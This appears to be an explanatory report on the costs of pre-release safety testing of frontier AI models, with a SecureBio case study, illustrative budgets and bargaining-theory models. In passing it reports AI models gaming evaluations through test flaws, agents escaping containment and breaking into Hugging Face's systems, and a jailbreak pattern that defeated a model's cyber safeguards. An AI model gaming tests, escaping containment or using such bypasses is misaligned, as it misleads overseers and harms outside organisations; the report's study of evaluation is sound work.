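# Who pays for safety testing of AI models before release: developers, independent evaluators and the cost of delay

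## Who tests a model before release, and what there is to pay for

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it to the public or uses it widely inside the company. The term mostly applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or working with pathogens. They also look for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or doing things nobody asked for, and for safeguards that a determined user can get around. Developers do most of this testing themselves, but OpenAI has also given outside organisations early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

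That outside testing requires money for salaries, experts and computing power. It also takes the attention of the developer's own engineers and lawyers, and it takes time, during which the model is not yet on sale. How developers, evaluators, donors and governments share this burden affects who gets to test, how thoroughly they test and how much people should trust the results.

### The parties

The developer trains the model and decides when to release it. In nearly every case so far, the developer has also decided whether an outsider tests it first. OpenAI's safety framework commits the company to outside testing of the capabilities it tracks only if it judges that a release warrants deeper study, and only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such documents, gave OpenAI's 25% on replication by third parties.

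As of September 2026, no law required developers to have outsiders test a model before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Illinois comes closest with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the statute, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The audit checks the company's conduct rather than testing each new model.

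*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a small number of private external evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a small number of government agencies. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, though that presumably includes many that never get access to a model before its release. METR and SecureBio are nonprofits. METR is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can finish on its own, and SecureBio tests what models know and can do in biology. Among commercial evaluators, Irregular specialises in cybersecurity, and xAI names LatchBio as an outside tester of its Grok models before and after release. The consulting firm Accenture joined them in September 2026 under a contract that places its staff inside Anthropic.

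The two government institutes that test frontier models most regularly are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members also include the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives its purpose as building shared methods of measurement, so members do not necessarily test unreleased models.

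*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats the funders of evaluators as a separate type of actor. They are foundations, government agencies, corporate investors and venture capital. A funder need not take part in any particular test. For example, a foundation may pay a nonprofit's salaries for years, and the nonprofit may then test a model for a developer that never pays it anything.

The cost of an outside assessment depends on what the assessor does for the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three functions. An assessor can confirm the developer's own results by re-running its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. It can use its own methods to check how robust the developer's conclusions are. It can also supplement the developer's staff when they lack expertise or are too few, doing work the developer would otherwise have to do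 itself.

Cost already influences which of these a developer asks for. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, the question was how dangerous the model could become if a malicious actor retrained it. OpenAI ran the retraining experiments in-house and asked outsiders to review the method, saying that few organisations other than the major laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat such work. The reviews led to changes, but the reviewers did not repeat the experiments, as a better-funded field of evaluators might have done.

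### One evaluation from scoping to publication

In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI before the model was released. The case is useful because SecureBio has published both its findings and its general terms of work, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers.

An evaluation begins with decisions about which risks to test, on which version of the model, and with which protections switched off. SecureBio chooses its own methods and asks for a version as close as possible to the one the public will get. It also asks for one without safety filters or safety training, so that it can see what the model could do if someone defeated the safeguards. For the testing of GPT-5.5, OpenAI turned off the filter that normally blocks hazardous biology requests before they reach the model.

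Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers all of its assessors compensation, either in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the result. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, and it promises to disclose which companies pay.

From 2 to 9 April, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints, saved versions of a model still under development. It gave the later one four question-and-answer tests. The best known, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, and SecureBio ran the full set at least ten times to average out variation in the model's answers. The checkpoint scored 52.0%, more than any human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio also gave the model multi-step tasks using software tools. On one group of nine protein-design tasks, the model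 refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining runs.

Alongside the automated tests, three SecureBio staff members with doctorates spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two checkpoints. They found that the model usually avoided giving practical help with dangerous work, but that rewording a request could weaken its refusals. SecureBio did not systematically try to break the safeguards, so it left open whether they would hold against a motivated user.

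In principle, the developer then fixes the problems that testing found. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers repeat this cycle of tests and fixes until they decide to release the model. It is hard to tell how often outside findings change a model. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the work of CAISI and UK AISI with concrete improvements to its systems, but this is the developer's own account. Each fix produces a new version of the model, which a careful evaluator would also want to test, so every round of the cycle adds to the cost.

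Some testing can also happen after release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a later OpenAI model, which went to a limited group of organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio measured the model's capabilities before that release but tested its biology safeguards only after those organisations had access. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90%.

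Publication is the last step. SecureBio writes its own report and shows it to the developer first, so that the developer can mark confidential business information for removal. SecureBio's rules do not allow developers to cut results because they are unfavourable. OpenAI's contract excerpts, however, require its written approval before an assessor publishes findings on an unreleased model, so an evaluator's freedom to report bad results depends partly on the developer's goodwill.

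### Three kinds of cost

Direct costs are what the evaluator spends to produce its findings. The first of these, the cost of building the test, usually comes well before any particular model is tested. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, treat developing an evaluation as a separate job from conducting one, though they grant that the boundary blurs. The distinction matters a good deal for the bill because a test can be reused. SecureBio already had its virology test when GPT-5.5 arrived, and needed only to run it. The same test can also serve other clients. In February 2026 SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to supply biological evaluations, including the virology test. An evaluator that charges a developer only for the days of testing is therefore leaving out the cost of building the test, which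 somebody else has paid.

Human baselines are largely part of this up-front cost. A baseline is the score of human experts on the same test, and without one a reader cannot tell whether a score such as 52% is alarming. Experts are expensive, which is probably why baselines tend to be limited. SecureBio notes that its experts often answer only a subset of the questions. In one comparison, the only expert who did better than GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions. SecureBio had expert baselines for three of the nine protein-design tasks.

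Testing a model takes much more labour than the hours of conversation with it, because someone has to read the records of what it did and check whether it scored points by exploiting a flaw in the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4. The model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from such exploits, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. An evaluator that skimped on review to save money would have published the higher figure.

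Computing power, or compute, is the direct cost that grows fastest as tests become more ambitious. Developers measure a model's use in tokens, the short chunks of text it reads and writes. In tests of hacking skill on simulated networks, UK AISI raised the allowance for an attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens. OpenAI reports that performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. A tight compute budget therefore makes a result less precise and also biases it towards showing the model as safer than it is, since an attacker with more money could get more out of the model.

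GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out in September 2026, has a list price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. At those rates, one attempt with 100 million tokens costs between $1,000 and $5,000, depending on the mix of tokens read and written, and one with 10 million costs between $100 and $500. UK AISI ran its tests on earlier models, so these figures estimate the cost of an equivalent run on Astra, not what the institute paid.

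The actual costs of testing are seldom made public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of twelve evaluation projects, judged independence from outward signs because contract terms were undisclosed. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report state who the auditor was and what resources it had, and OpenAI's playbook recommends listing tokens, retries, elapsed time and the cost of running the model. Until such disclosure is routine, outsiders have to estimate costs from days, hours and token counts.

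Most of those counts concern capability. The virology test measures what a model knows, METR's time horizon measures how much it can do alone, and UK AISI's simulated networks measure hacking skill. None of them shows whether the safeguards work. More of the cost of testing safeguards goes to skilled attackers, so the price of a question-and-answer benchmark is a poor basis for budgeting that work. UK AISI's specialists, for example, found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cyber content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, and they built custom software to apply it across long exchanges.

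Where no contract assigns the direct costs, the evaluator pays them. The money comes from taxpayers for a government institute, owners for a firm, and donors for a nonprofit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls donor support unpredictable and too small. SecureBio takes no fee for some of its engagements, and METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, so the statement in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations is too broad about who pays. Compute is the exception to evaluators covering their own costs, because the developer is already running the model and can let them use it without charge. METR discloses that it does not pay for all the computing it uses.

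Access costs are the developer's expenses for letting an outside evaluator test the model. Engineers must set up a separate version of the model, sometimes with its protections removed, and keep it working during the tests. Lawyers draft the confidentiality terms and review the report. Security staff must make sure that nobody copies the model or learns how to defeat its filters. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual protections as temporary accounts, activity logs, encrypted transfers and screening of personnel, and notes that the company may have few people able to set these up. Deeper access costs more, because an evaluator who inspects the model's internal workings or retrains it needs close supervision, while one who just sends questions and reads the answers needs only an account.

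By default the developer bears these costs, because only the developer can grant access to the model. The evaluator still has to pay its own lawyers and secure its own computers. Developers' claims about the security costs of outside testing call for some caution, because the same measures can serve other purposes. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of everything the model does, all of which also protect the company's own development work. Only the extra effort that an outsider causes should count as a cost of the evaluation. That cost can fall with practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would reduce negotiation over terms, and that a single liaison at the developer could handle the coordination.

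Containment, the measures that keep a model under test from affecting the outside world, has become a larger expense now that evaluators test agents. An agent that fails at its task can try another tool or route, which may take it outside the test environment. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) describes four protective designs: several supervisors with different vantage points, an independent check that the controls work, monitoring that gives the agent no feedback, and a coordinated shutdown. Lu says the first three add computation, human review or time. The developer or the evaluator pays for them, depending on who hosts the test environment.

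In July 2026 containment failed during a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lu makes the general point that testing can harm organisations that neither built the model nor took part in evaluating it. Neither the developer nor the evaluator has a natural reason to budget for that harm.

Delay cost is what a developer loses for each day that testing holds back a release. It arises only when testing is the last step left before release, so an evaluation that runs alongside the developer's own final checks adds none. The developer bears the loss if it waits for the test to finish.

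Delay differs from the other costs because a developer with no legal duty to wait can avoid it by shortening the test or releasing the model without one. When time is short, the evaluator may have to test less, as SecureBio did when it cut the scope of its work on GPT-6 Astra to fit the few days on offer. The people who will live with the less thoroughly tested model then bear more risk, which is not billed as a testing expense.

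### Who funds the evaluations that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper, is the most systematic attempt to trace how testing is funded. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. It then matches each evaluation to the organisation that carried it out, and links that organisation to its funders using what evaluators and funders disclose.

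Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% (about 353) are internal, meaning that developers tested their own models. Others did the remaining 166 or so. Each system card has an average of between four and five internal evaluations and about two others. The averages don't show how the outside tests are spread, and the count treats a week's work by a government institute the same as an afternoon's work. Even so, developers pay for most safety testing by doing it themselves.

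The pool of outside evaluators is also small, and the same ones appear in the system cards of different developers. Some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds evaluators across the network. Some repetition is expected in a field of this size, but the paper finds significantly more concentration than would occur if funders chose evaluators at random. A few budget decisions could therefore determine how much outside testing there is, though the finding does not establish that funders influence results.

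The map misses any fees or free compute that an evaluator receives from a developer and does not disclose, so the true number of ties between developers and their testers can only be higher than the number shown. It is unclear whether funding is more or less concentrated than the map suggests, because the undisclosed money might come from the same few sources or from many small ones. System cards also create a selection problem because developers write them, and the map would omit any outside test that a developer chose not to cite.

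### An illustrative budget for four weeks

To compare the sizes of these costs, suppose an outside evaluator spends four weeks, or 20 working days, testing one frontier model on biology and hacking. All amounts in the table are in US dollars, and every quantity and rate is an illustrative assumption except the token prices, which are those of GPT-6 Astra. Assuming nine input tokens for every output token during agent tasks, the blended price is $14 per million tokens.

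| Item | Assumption | Cost | Who bears it without a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's staff | 4 people at $250,000 a year each, overheads included | $77,000 | Evaluator |
| Outside domain experts | 3 people, 40 hours each, $200 an hour | $24,000 | Evaluator |
| Human baseline for one new test | 20 experts, 10 hours each, $150 an hour | $30,000 | Evaluator |
| Compute, agent tasks | 30 tasks, 10 runs each, 10 million tokens a run | $42,000 | Evaluator, unless the developer waives it |
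| Compute, question tests | 1,000 questions, 10 runs each, 5,000 tokens an answer, all at the writing price | $2,500 | Evaluator, unless the developer waives it |
| Review of agent records | 300 runs, half an hour each, $120 an hour | $18,000 | Evaluator |
| Developer's engineers and liaison | Equivalent of 2 people full time at $500,000 a year each | $77,000 | Developer |
| Legal and publication review | 60 hours at $400 an hour | $24,000 | Developer |
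| Extra security and monitoring | Lump sum | $20,000 | Developer |

The direct costs are $193,500 and the access costs are $121,000, for a total of $314,500. This total excludes the cost of building the existing tests and any share of the evaluator's costs in the months between engagements.

The token allowance is one of the two assumptions that matter most. At 100 million tokens a run, the upper figure in UK AISI's tests, the agent tasks alone cost $420,000, which raises compute from under a quarter of the direct costs to about three quarters. A nonprofit paying list price would then have to run fewer tasks or allow fewer tokens for each. Free compute from the developer removes that choice, and it costs the developer only what it spends to run the model, which may be less than the list price.

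The cost also depends on the number of versions tested. If the developer delivers a new checkpoint halfway through and the evaluator repeats the agent tasks, compute and review add another $60,000. The evaluator cannot control this cost, which depends entirely on how close the model is to its final version when testing begins.

The table omits the cost of delay because it depends on the developer's business and on how far the test overlaps with other work. If 15 of the 20 working days run alongside the developer's own preparations and only five hold up the release, delay costs more than all the other items combined once each day of it costs the developer more than about $63,000.

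## Bargaining models of how the cost is divided

The four-week budget shows who pays for each item unless a contract shifts the cost to the other side. How much a contract shifts depends on what each side gains from the test and what each could do without it. Economists use bargaining theory to predict a price from these two factors.

### A fee that splits the surplus

*Fine-tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) explains the standard approach, which John Nash set out in 1950. Two parties can both gain from an agreement but have to decide how to share the surplus. If they fail to agree, each gets a known payoff, called the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over that point. With equal bargaining power, each gets half of the surplus.

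For a developer and an external evaluator, disagreement means that the developer releases the model without the test. Five quantities then determine the fee:

- V is the developer's extra gain from releasing with the evaluation rather than without it. It might come from customers' trust or from flaws caught early, and it is net of the developer's access costs.
- m is the value that the evaluator's mission puts on doing the test.
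- c is the evaluator's cost.
- L is the delay cost.
- b is the evaluator's bargaining power, between 0 and 1.

If the developer pays a fee p, it gains V − L − p and the evaluator gains p + m − c. Adding the two gives the surplus, S = V + m − c − L. The fee drops out because it only moves money between them. When bargaining power is unequal, the two sides maximise a weighted product, (p + m − c)^b × (V − L − p)^(1 − b). The solution gives the evaluator a fraction b of the surplus, so p + m − c = bS, and the fee is

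p = c − m + bS.

Suppose V is $10 million, m is $1 million, c is $2 million and L is $3 million. The surplus is $6 million. These round numbers are for illustration, and the evaluator's cost is about ten times the direct costs in the four-week budget. The table shows the results under different assumptions, in millions of dollars.

| Case | Surplus | Fee | Evaluator's cash result | Evaluator's gain, mission included | Developer's gain |
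|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power, b = 0.5 | 6 | 4.0 | +2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Weak evaluator, b = 0.1 | 6 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Weak evaluator that cares more, m = 3 | 8 | −0.2 | −2.2 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Weak evaluator with a donor's grant of 1 | 7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 6.3 |

With equal bargaining power, the evaluator makes a profit. If its share of the power, b, is only 0.1, the fee is $1.6 million and the evaluator subsidises the test by $400,000. It still agrees because it values the work at $1 million. In this example, any evaluator with less than a sixth of the bargaining power would subsidise the developer.

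The formula implies that the more a mission-driven evaluator cares about doing the test, the less it gets paid. In the third row, it cares enough to pay the developer $200,000 for access, though in practice the fee would probably stop at zero. That is one possible explanation for SecureBio's free engagements. Another is that an evaluator may refuse payment to protect its independence, which the formula doesn't account for. An evaluator that refuses all fees can take part only when the value it places on the test and its donors' funding together cover the cost.

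Part of a donor's grant to the evaluator can also end up with the developer. In the last row, a grant of $1 million for this particular test lowers the developer's fee by $900,000, so most of the money reaches the developer, although the donor meant to support the evaluator. This happens only if the evaluator would otherwise have charged a fee. Where the evaluator charges nothing and could not otherwise afford the work, the grant pays for a test that would not have taken place.

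By the same reasoning, the side that pays a bill may not be the side that bears the cost. If the developer supplies $500,000 of computing power that the evaluator would have bought, the evaluator's cost and the fee both fall by $500,000, and neither side is better off. If the test becomes $1 million more expensive, the surplus shrinks by $1 million, and the two sides share the loss according to their bargaining power. A developer with 90% of that power bears 90% of the increase, whichever side receives the invoice. This assumes that the fee can adjust, which a standard contract or a policy of charging nothing prevents.

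Delay can also stop the deal altogether. With the other figures unchanged, no fee suits both sides once the delay cost exceeds $9 million.

### Impatience and alternating offers

Nash's solution takes bargaining power as given. Laufer and colleagues also point out that it is a normative rule for sharing gains rather than a description of how people bargain. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein derived a division from the bargaining process itself. One party proposes a split, and the other accepts it or rejects it and makes a counter-offer in the next round. They alternate until one accepts. Each round of delay reduces the value of the eventual deal, and may reduce it more for one side than the other.

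A discount factor measures this impatience. A factor of 0.90 means that a dollar agreed in the next round is worth 90 cents now. Call the first proposer's factor d1 and the other side's d2. Suppose the first party keeps a share x whenever it proposes, and the second keeps y whenever it proposes. The first party needs to offer only as much as the second could get by waiting, so 1 − x = d2 × y. By the same logic, 1 − y = d1 × x. Solving the two equations gives

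x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2).

Suppose a developer has a discount factor of 0.90 because rivals are about to launch, and an evaluator has a factor of 0.99 because its staff draw their salaries either way. If the developer proposes first, it keeps 0.01 / 0.109, or about 9% of the surplus, and the evaluator gets the other 91%. Going first hardly helps the developer, which would still get about 8% if the evaluator made the first offer. If both sides had a factor of 0.99, the first proposer would keep just over half.

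When the sides can exchange offers quickly, Rubinstein's division approaches Nash's, and the sides' relative impatience determines b. The discount factors here imply a b of about 0.91, which would put the fee in the earlier example at about $6.5 million, compared with the $7 million maximum the developer would agree to pay.

The developer loses the delay cost L while the test runs, even if the two sides agree on a fee within an hour. Impatience is separate from L and concerns the time they spend negotiating. A standing contract, signed months before a model is ready, could remove most of the problem of impatience without reducing L.

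A fee close to the developer's maximum would be very different from current practice, in which some evaluators work for free. The main thing missing from Rubinstein's basic game is the developer's option to stop negotiating before the evaluator agrees.

### What the developer can do without a deal

A developer under no legal duty can end the talks and release the model untested. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton studied how such an outside option changes the result of bargaining by alternating offers. The option has no effect if it is worth less than what the party would get by continuing to bargain. If it is worth more, the other side has to match it but has no reason to offer more than that.

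Suppose a tested release is worth 100 to the two sides together. With the discount factors above and no outside option, the developer gets about 9. If releasing untested is worth 80 to the developer, it will refuse anything lower, so it gets 80, or slightly more if it makes the first offer, and the evaluator gets the rest. If an untested release were worth only 5, the developer would still get about 9, because its threat to walk away would not be credible.

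Nash's formula gives a different answer if 80 is the developer's disagreement point. With equal power, the two sides split the remaining 20 and the developer ends up with 90. This answer is better if the developer can release first and negotiate afterwards, because it then already has the 80 and only the extra 20 is left to share. If release ends the negotiation, the earlier answer is better, because the developer has to choose between the 80 and a deal.

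The second case is realistic for some kinds of testing, such as SecureBio's work on the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol after the model's limited release. A developer in that position is earning revenue, so it has much less reason to hurry. The public loses some of the protection that testing before release would have given, but this doesn't weaken the developer's bargaining position.

Now suppose a law forbids release without an external test, so the developer can no longer walk away with 80. Its share falls back to about 9 and the evaluator's rises from 20 to 91, although the evaluator does the same work. The developer's hurry gave the evaluator little leverage when the developer could walk away, but gives it a great deal once the test is a legal duty.

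Suppose, in the dollar example, that a release is worth $100 million and the developer cannot proceed without the test. V is then 100 and the surplus is $96 million. With equal bargaining power, the fee is $49 million for a test that costs $2 million. A duty to test that does not address price or supply could therefore be very profitable for a single licensed evaluator.

Competition would lower the fee. If a second evaluator offered an equally acceptable test for $1.5 million, the first could not charge much more than that. But evaluators may also compete by being lenient, which is the problem of evaluator shopping. A regulator could instead fix the fee, for example at cost plus 10%, or $2.2 million here, so that the developer's hurry would not affect the price. The regulator would then have to adjust the fee as costs change. If a thorough test came to need ten times as many tokens and the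 fee stayed at $2.2 million, the evaluator would have to shrink the test or stop offering it.

### Fine-tuning games

In the nearest published models, AI companies bargain with one another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reviews game-theoretic work on AI that covers data sharing, openness, market entry and regulation, and none of the models it describes has an evaluator as a player. The fees and percentages above are therefore illustrations based on general theory and invented numbers, not estimates from real contracts.

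In the earlier work on fine-tuning, a generalist develops a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for one field. Laufer and colleagues assume that both seek profit and know each other's costs. The two first agree how to share the revenue. The generalist then develops the technology to a chosen level of performance, and the specialist decides whether to improve it further. In one example, they agree that the generalist will receive 80% of the revenue. The generalist reaches a performance level of 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. This brings in revenue of 25, of which the generalist gets 20 and the specialist 5. In the basic version of the model, both get nothing if they fail to agree.

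The revenue split affects quality because each side invests according to its share. Suppose each side's cost is the square of its improvement multiplied by a constant, c0 for the generalist and c1 for the specialist. If the generalist's share of revenue is δ, it raises quality to δ/(2 × c0), and the specialist adds (1 − δ)/(2 × c1). Giving one side a larger share therefore increases its investment and reduces the other's.

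As a result, even a generalist with the power to dictate terms may choose to share revenue. If its cost coefficient is twice the specialist's, it profits most by taking two thirds of the revenue and leaving the rest to pay for improvements that the specialist can make more cheaply. Even when the specialist's costs are so high that it adds almost nothing, it gets a quarter of the revenue under Nash's solution, because the product cannot reach the market without its consent.

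Specialists fall into three groups. A contributor improves the technology before selling it, a free-rider sells it as it is, and an abstainer stays out. Laufer and colleagues show that two conditions, assessed before a specialist does any work, usually determine its group. The first is that its share of the revenue already covers its fixed costs, and the second is that a small investment would earn back more than it costs. A specialist contributes if both hold, free-rides if only the first holds, and abstains if neither does. If only the second holds, it contributes if some larger investment would turn a profit and abstains otherwise.

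An evaluator could also free-ride by lending its name to a system card after hardly any testing. Paying it more would not necessarily help. In the fine-tuning game, a larger revenue share encourages effort because better performance brings in more revenue. A flat fee agreed in advance gives the evaluator no such incentive, so its motive to test properly has to come from its mission, its reputation or somebody checking its work.

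Offering the evaluator a share of revenue would make things worse. Like the specialist in the game, the evaluator would earn more when the product sold better. But a good evaluation sometimes produces a finding that delays the release or puts customers off, and the evaluator would lose money by reporting it. OpenAI has stated that no payment to its assessors depends on the result, which rules out this kind of arrangement, at least formally.

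An evaluator also lacks the single specialist's power to keep the product off the market by refusing a deal, unless a law or a major customer insists on the test. That power is why the specialist can demand a quarter of the revenue for almost no work. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a generalist may have a second route to market, and they account for this by adding more specialists. One specialist can then stay out while others reach a deal, which is closer to the position of an evaluator whom the developer can replace or do without.

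### How a duty on one party can lower safety

The 2025 paper adds a regulator and a second attribute, safety, to the same game. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both, with strict penalties for falling short. The generalist then invests, followed by the specialist. The main finding is that a weak requirement aimed mostly at the specialist can leave the product less safe than no requirement at all.

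A small example in which the companies invest only in safety shows how a weak requirement on the specialist can make a product less safe. Both companies have a cost coefficient of 1, and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. If they share revenue equally, the generalist invests up to a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. The product reaches 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to bring the product to at least 0.49, slightly below the level the companies already reached. The specialist has to meet that requirement whatever level of safety the generalist delivers, so the generalist can invest nothing, collect half of the revenue of 0.49, and earn 0.245. Safety falls to 0.49, and the specialist does all the work for about 0.005, which is still better than abandoning the product.

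A 0.01 drop in safety is trivial, but larger drops are possible. With these costs and an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by as much as a quarter. A requirement at or above 0.50 cannot lower safety as long as the companies stay in the market. A requirement on the generalist alone does not lower it either, because no company upstream of the generalist can leave the work to it.

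Laufer and colleagues also find a case in which regulation helps everyone. If the rule requires the generalist to reach a safety level of 0.50 and the specialist to bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises from 3/16 to 1/4. Without the rule, both could promise to invest this much, but the specialist would do better by cutting back when its turn came. The generalist would expect that and cut back first. The rule makes the promise credible, which may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

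Safety requirements can still backfire when the companies can renegotiate their shares of revenue. The 2025 paper reports 49,686 simulated games with different requirements and revenue splits, and backfiring occurs under all three of the rules it tests for choosing the split. Laufer and colleagues also prove that, for every game that meets three conditions, at least one weak requirement backfires. Costs must be quadratic, both companies must be willing to invest in safety and performance without regulation, and work on either safety or performance must not raise the cost of the other beyond a certain limit.

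This result about incentives depends on particular assumptions and has not been measured in a real market. In the model, safety is a single number that everyone can observe, and most of the analysis has only one specialist. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the work does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should choose audits, liability or taxes.

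For external testing, the corresponding worry is that a developer will do less of its own testing once an outsider has to test the model. Since developers do most of the testing, even a modest cut could outweigh what outsiders add. Whether the worry is justified depends on the evaluator's job. The specialist in the game has to fill any gap the generalist leaves, or it cannot sell the product. An evaluator hired to supplement the developer's staff is in a similar position. But an evaluator hired to check the developer's work can report a gap without filling it. If that evaluator is free to publish, a developer that skimps on testing risks a bad report, so requiring external testing could lead the developer to test more.

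A law that sets standards for both parties' work would be safer than one that only requires an outside report. The game's results support this design in general terms but don't show what the standards should be. Setting a safety level for a frontier model is also much harder than choosing one in an equation.

### Repeated dealing, hidden risks and people outside the bargain

The simple fee formula describes a single deal, but evaluators usually hope to test the developer's next model as well. Suppose an evaluator gains $3 million from each engagement, as in the case of equal power, and discounts each successive engagement by a factor of 0.90. The future relationship is then worth $27 million to it. If a critical report would end that relationship, the evaluator has a strong reason to soften its criticism. The weak evaluator, which gains $600,000 from each engagement, has only $5.4 million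 at stake. An evaluator with more bargaining power within a deal can therefore be more dependent on getting the next one.

Repetition also has benefits, because an evaluator can spread the cost of building a test over several models, and a developer that treats one evaluator badly may find others wary. But once both sides can reward or punish each other later, many different fees become stable, and the formula no longer predicts a single one. It matters more whether the evaluator has other clients or income, and whether the developer can drop it without explanation.

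Private information is a more serious problem. In the fine-tuning game, costs are public, but in practice a developer can exaggerate its delay cost to get a discount. With equal bargaining power, claiming a delay cost of $5 million instead of $3 million lowers the fee from $4 million to $3 million. An evaluator, in turn, has an incentive to understate how much it values the work.

Such uncertainty can prevent worthwhile tests. Suppose the evaluator would accept $1 million, and the most the developer would pay is equally likely to be $2 million or $7 million. The evaluator does not know which, and can make only one final offer. If it asks for $2 million, it is certain to gain $1 million. If it asks for $7 million, it gains $6 million half the time, or $3 million on average. It will therefore ask for $7 million, and half the time the test will not happen even though both sides would have gained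 from it.

The developer may also know more than the evaluator about how risky the model is. Suppose V is $10 million for a developer with a sound model but −$5 million for one that expects the test to expose a serious flaw. The first will agree to a test, but the second would refuse even a free one, since it would lose $5 million from the findings and $3 million from the delay. Voluntary testing would then mostly reach the models that need it least. Customers could treat a refusal as a warning, which would make refusing more costly. That works only if they know the developer could have had a test, and with few evaluators and tight schedules, a developer usually has an innocent explanation for not having one.

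The people whom a dangerous model might harm don't take part in the negotiation. Only the evaluator's mission term, m, reflects their interests, and it may be far smaller than what they have at stake. Suppose that testing a model would prevent $20 million of expected harm to outsiders, but the delay costs $12 million. With the other figures unchanged, the surplus between developer and evaluator is −$3 million, so they don't make a deal, even though the test would have been worth $17 million with outsiders included. Laufer and colleagues note that a measure of social welfare would have to include external stakeholders as well as producers and consumers, and that such a measure is difficult to write down.

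Even when the two sides agree, they may choose the wrong test. In the original example, delay costs $3 million. Suppose a shorter test would cut this to $1 million. The evaluator values the shorter test less, so m falls from $1 million to $500,000, but customers can't tell the difference, so V stays the same. The surplus rises from $6 million to $7.5 million. The developer and evaluator can both gain by choosing the shorter test, even if it misses problems that will cost other people $5 million.

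## How long testing lasts, and who bears the delay

A shorter test can suit both the developer and the evaluator even when it leaves other people worse off. Its length depends on how quickly testing finds problems, how much each day of delay costs the developer, and how much of the harm from a missed flaw the developer would have to pay for.

### The test length a developer would choose

Let q be the probability that a model has a serious flaw, and H the harm the flaw would cause if nobody found it before release. Without testing, the expected harm is qH. Suppose testing finds the flaw within T days with probability 1 − exp(−kT), where k measures how fast the testers work. If k is 0.1, the chance is about 50% after a week and 94% after four weeks. Later days add less than earlier ones because the testers have probably found the flaw by then.

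The developer loses w for each day that testing holds up the release. It also bears a share s of any harm, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Its expected cost is

wT + s × qH × exp(−kT).

Another day of testing is worthwhile for the developer as long as it reduces the second term by more than w. The reduction per day is k × s × qH × exp(−kT), and setting this equal to w gives

T = (1/k) × ln(s × qH × k / w),

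or zero if the result is negative. When the whole test holds up the release, w × T is the delay cost that appeared as L in the bargaining models.

The table uses invented figures: an expected harm of $200 million, a k of 0.1 and a delay cost of $1 million a day.

| Share of harm the developer bears | Days of testing it chooses | Chance of finding the flaw | Cost of delay | Expected harm left | Total cost to everyone |
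|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 95% | $30m | $10m | $40m |
| A fifth | 14 | 75% | $14m | $50m | $64m |
| A twentieth | 0 | 0% | $0 | $200m | $200m |

A developer that bears a fifth of the harm stops testing 16 days earlier than one that bears all of it. Stopping earlier saves the developer $16 million in delay costs and adds $40 million to the expected harm, but it pays only $8 million of that harm. A developer that bears a twentieth would lose money on even the first day of testing. That day would cut expected harm by about $19 million, but the developer's share of that is about $950,000, slightly less than the cost of the day's delay.

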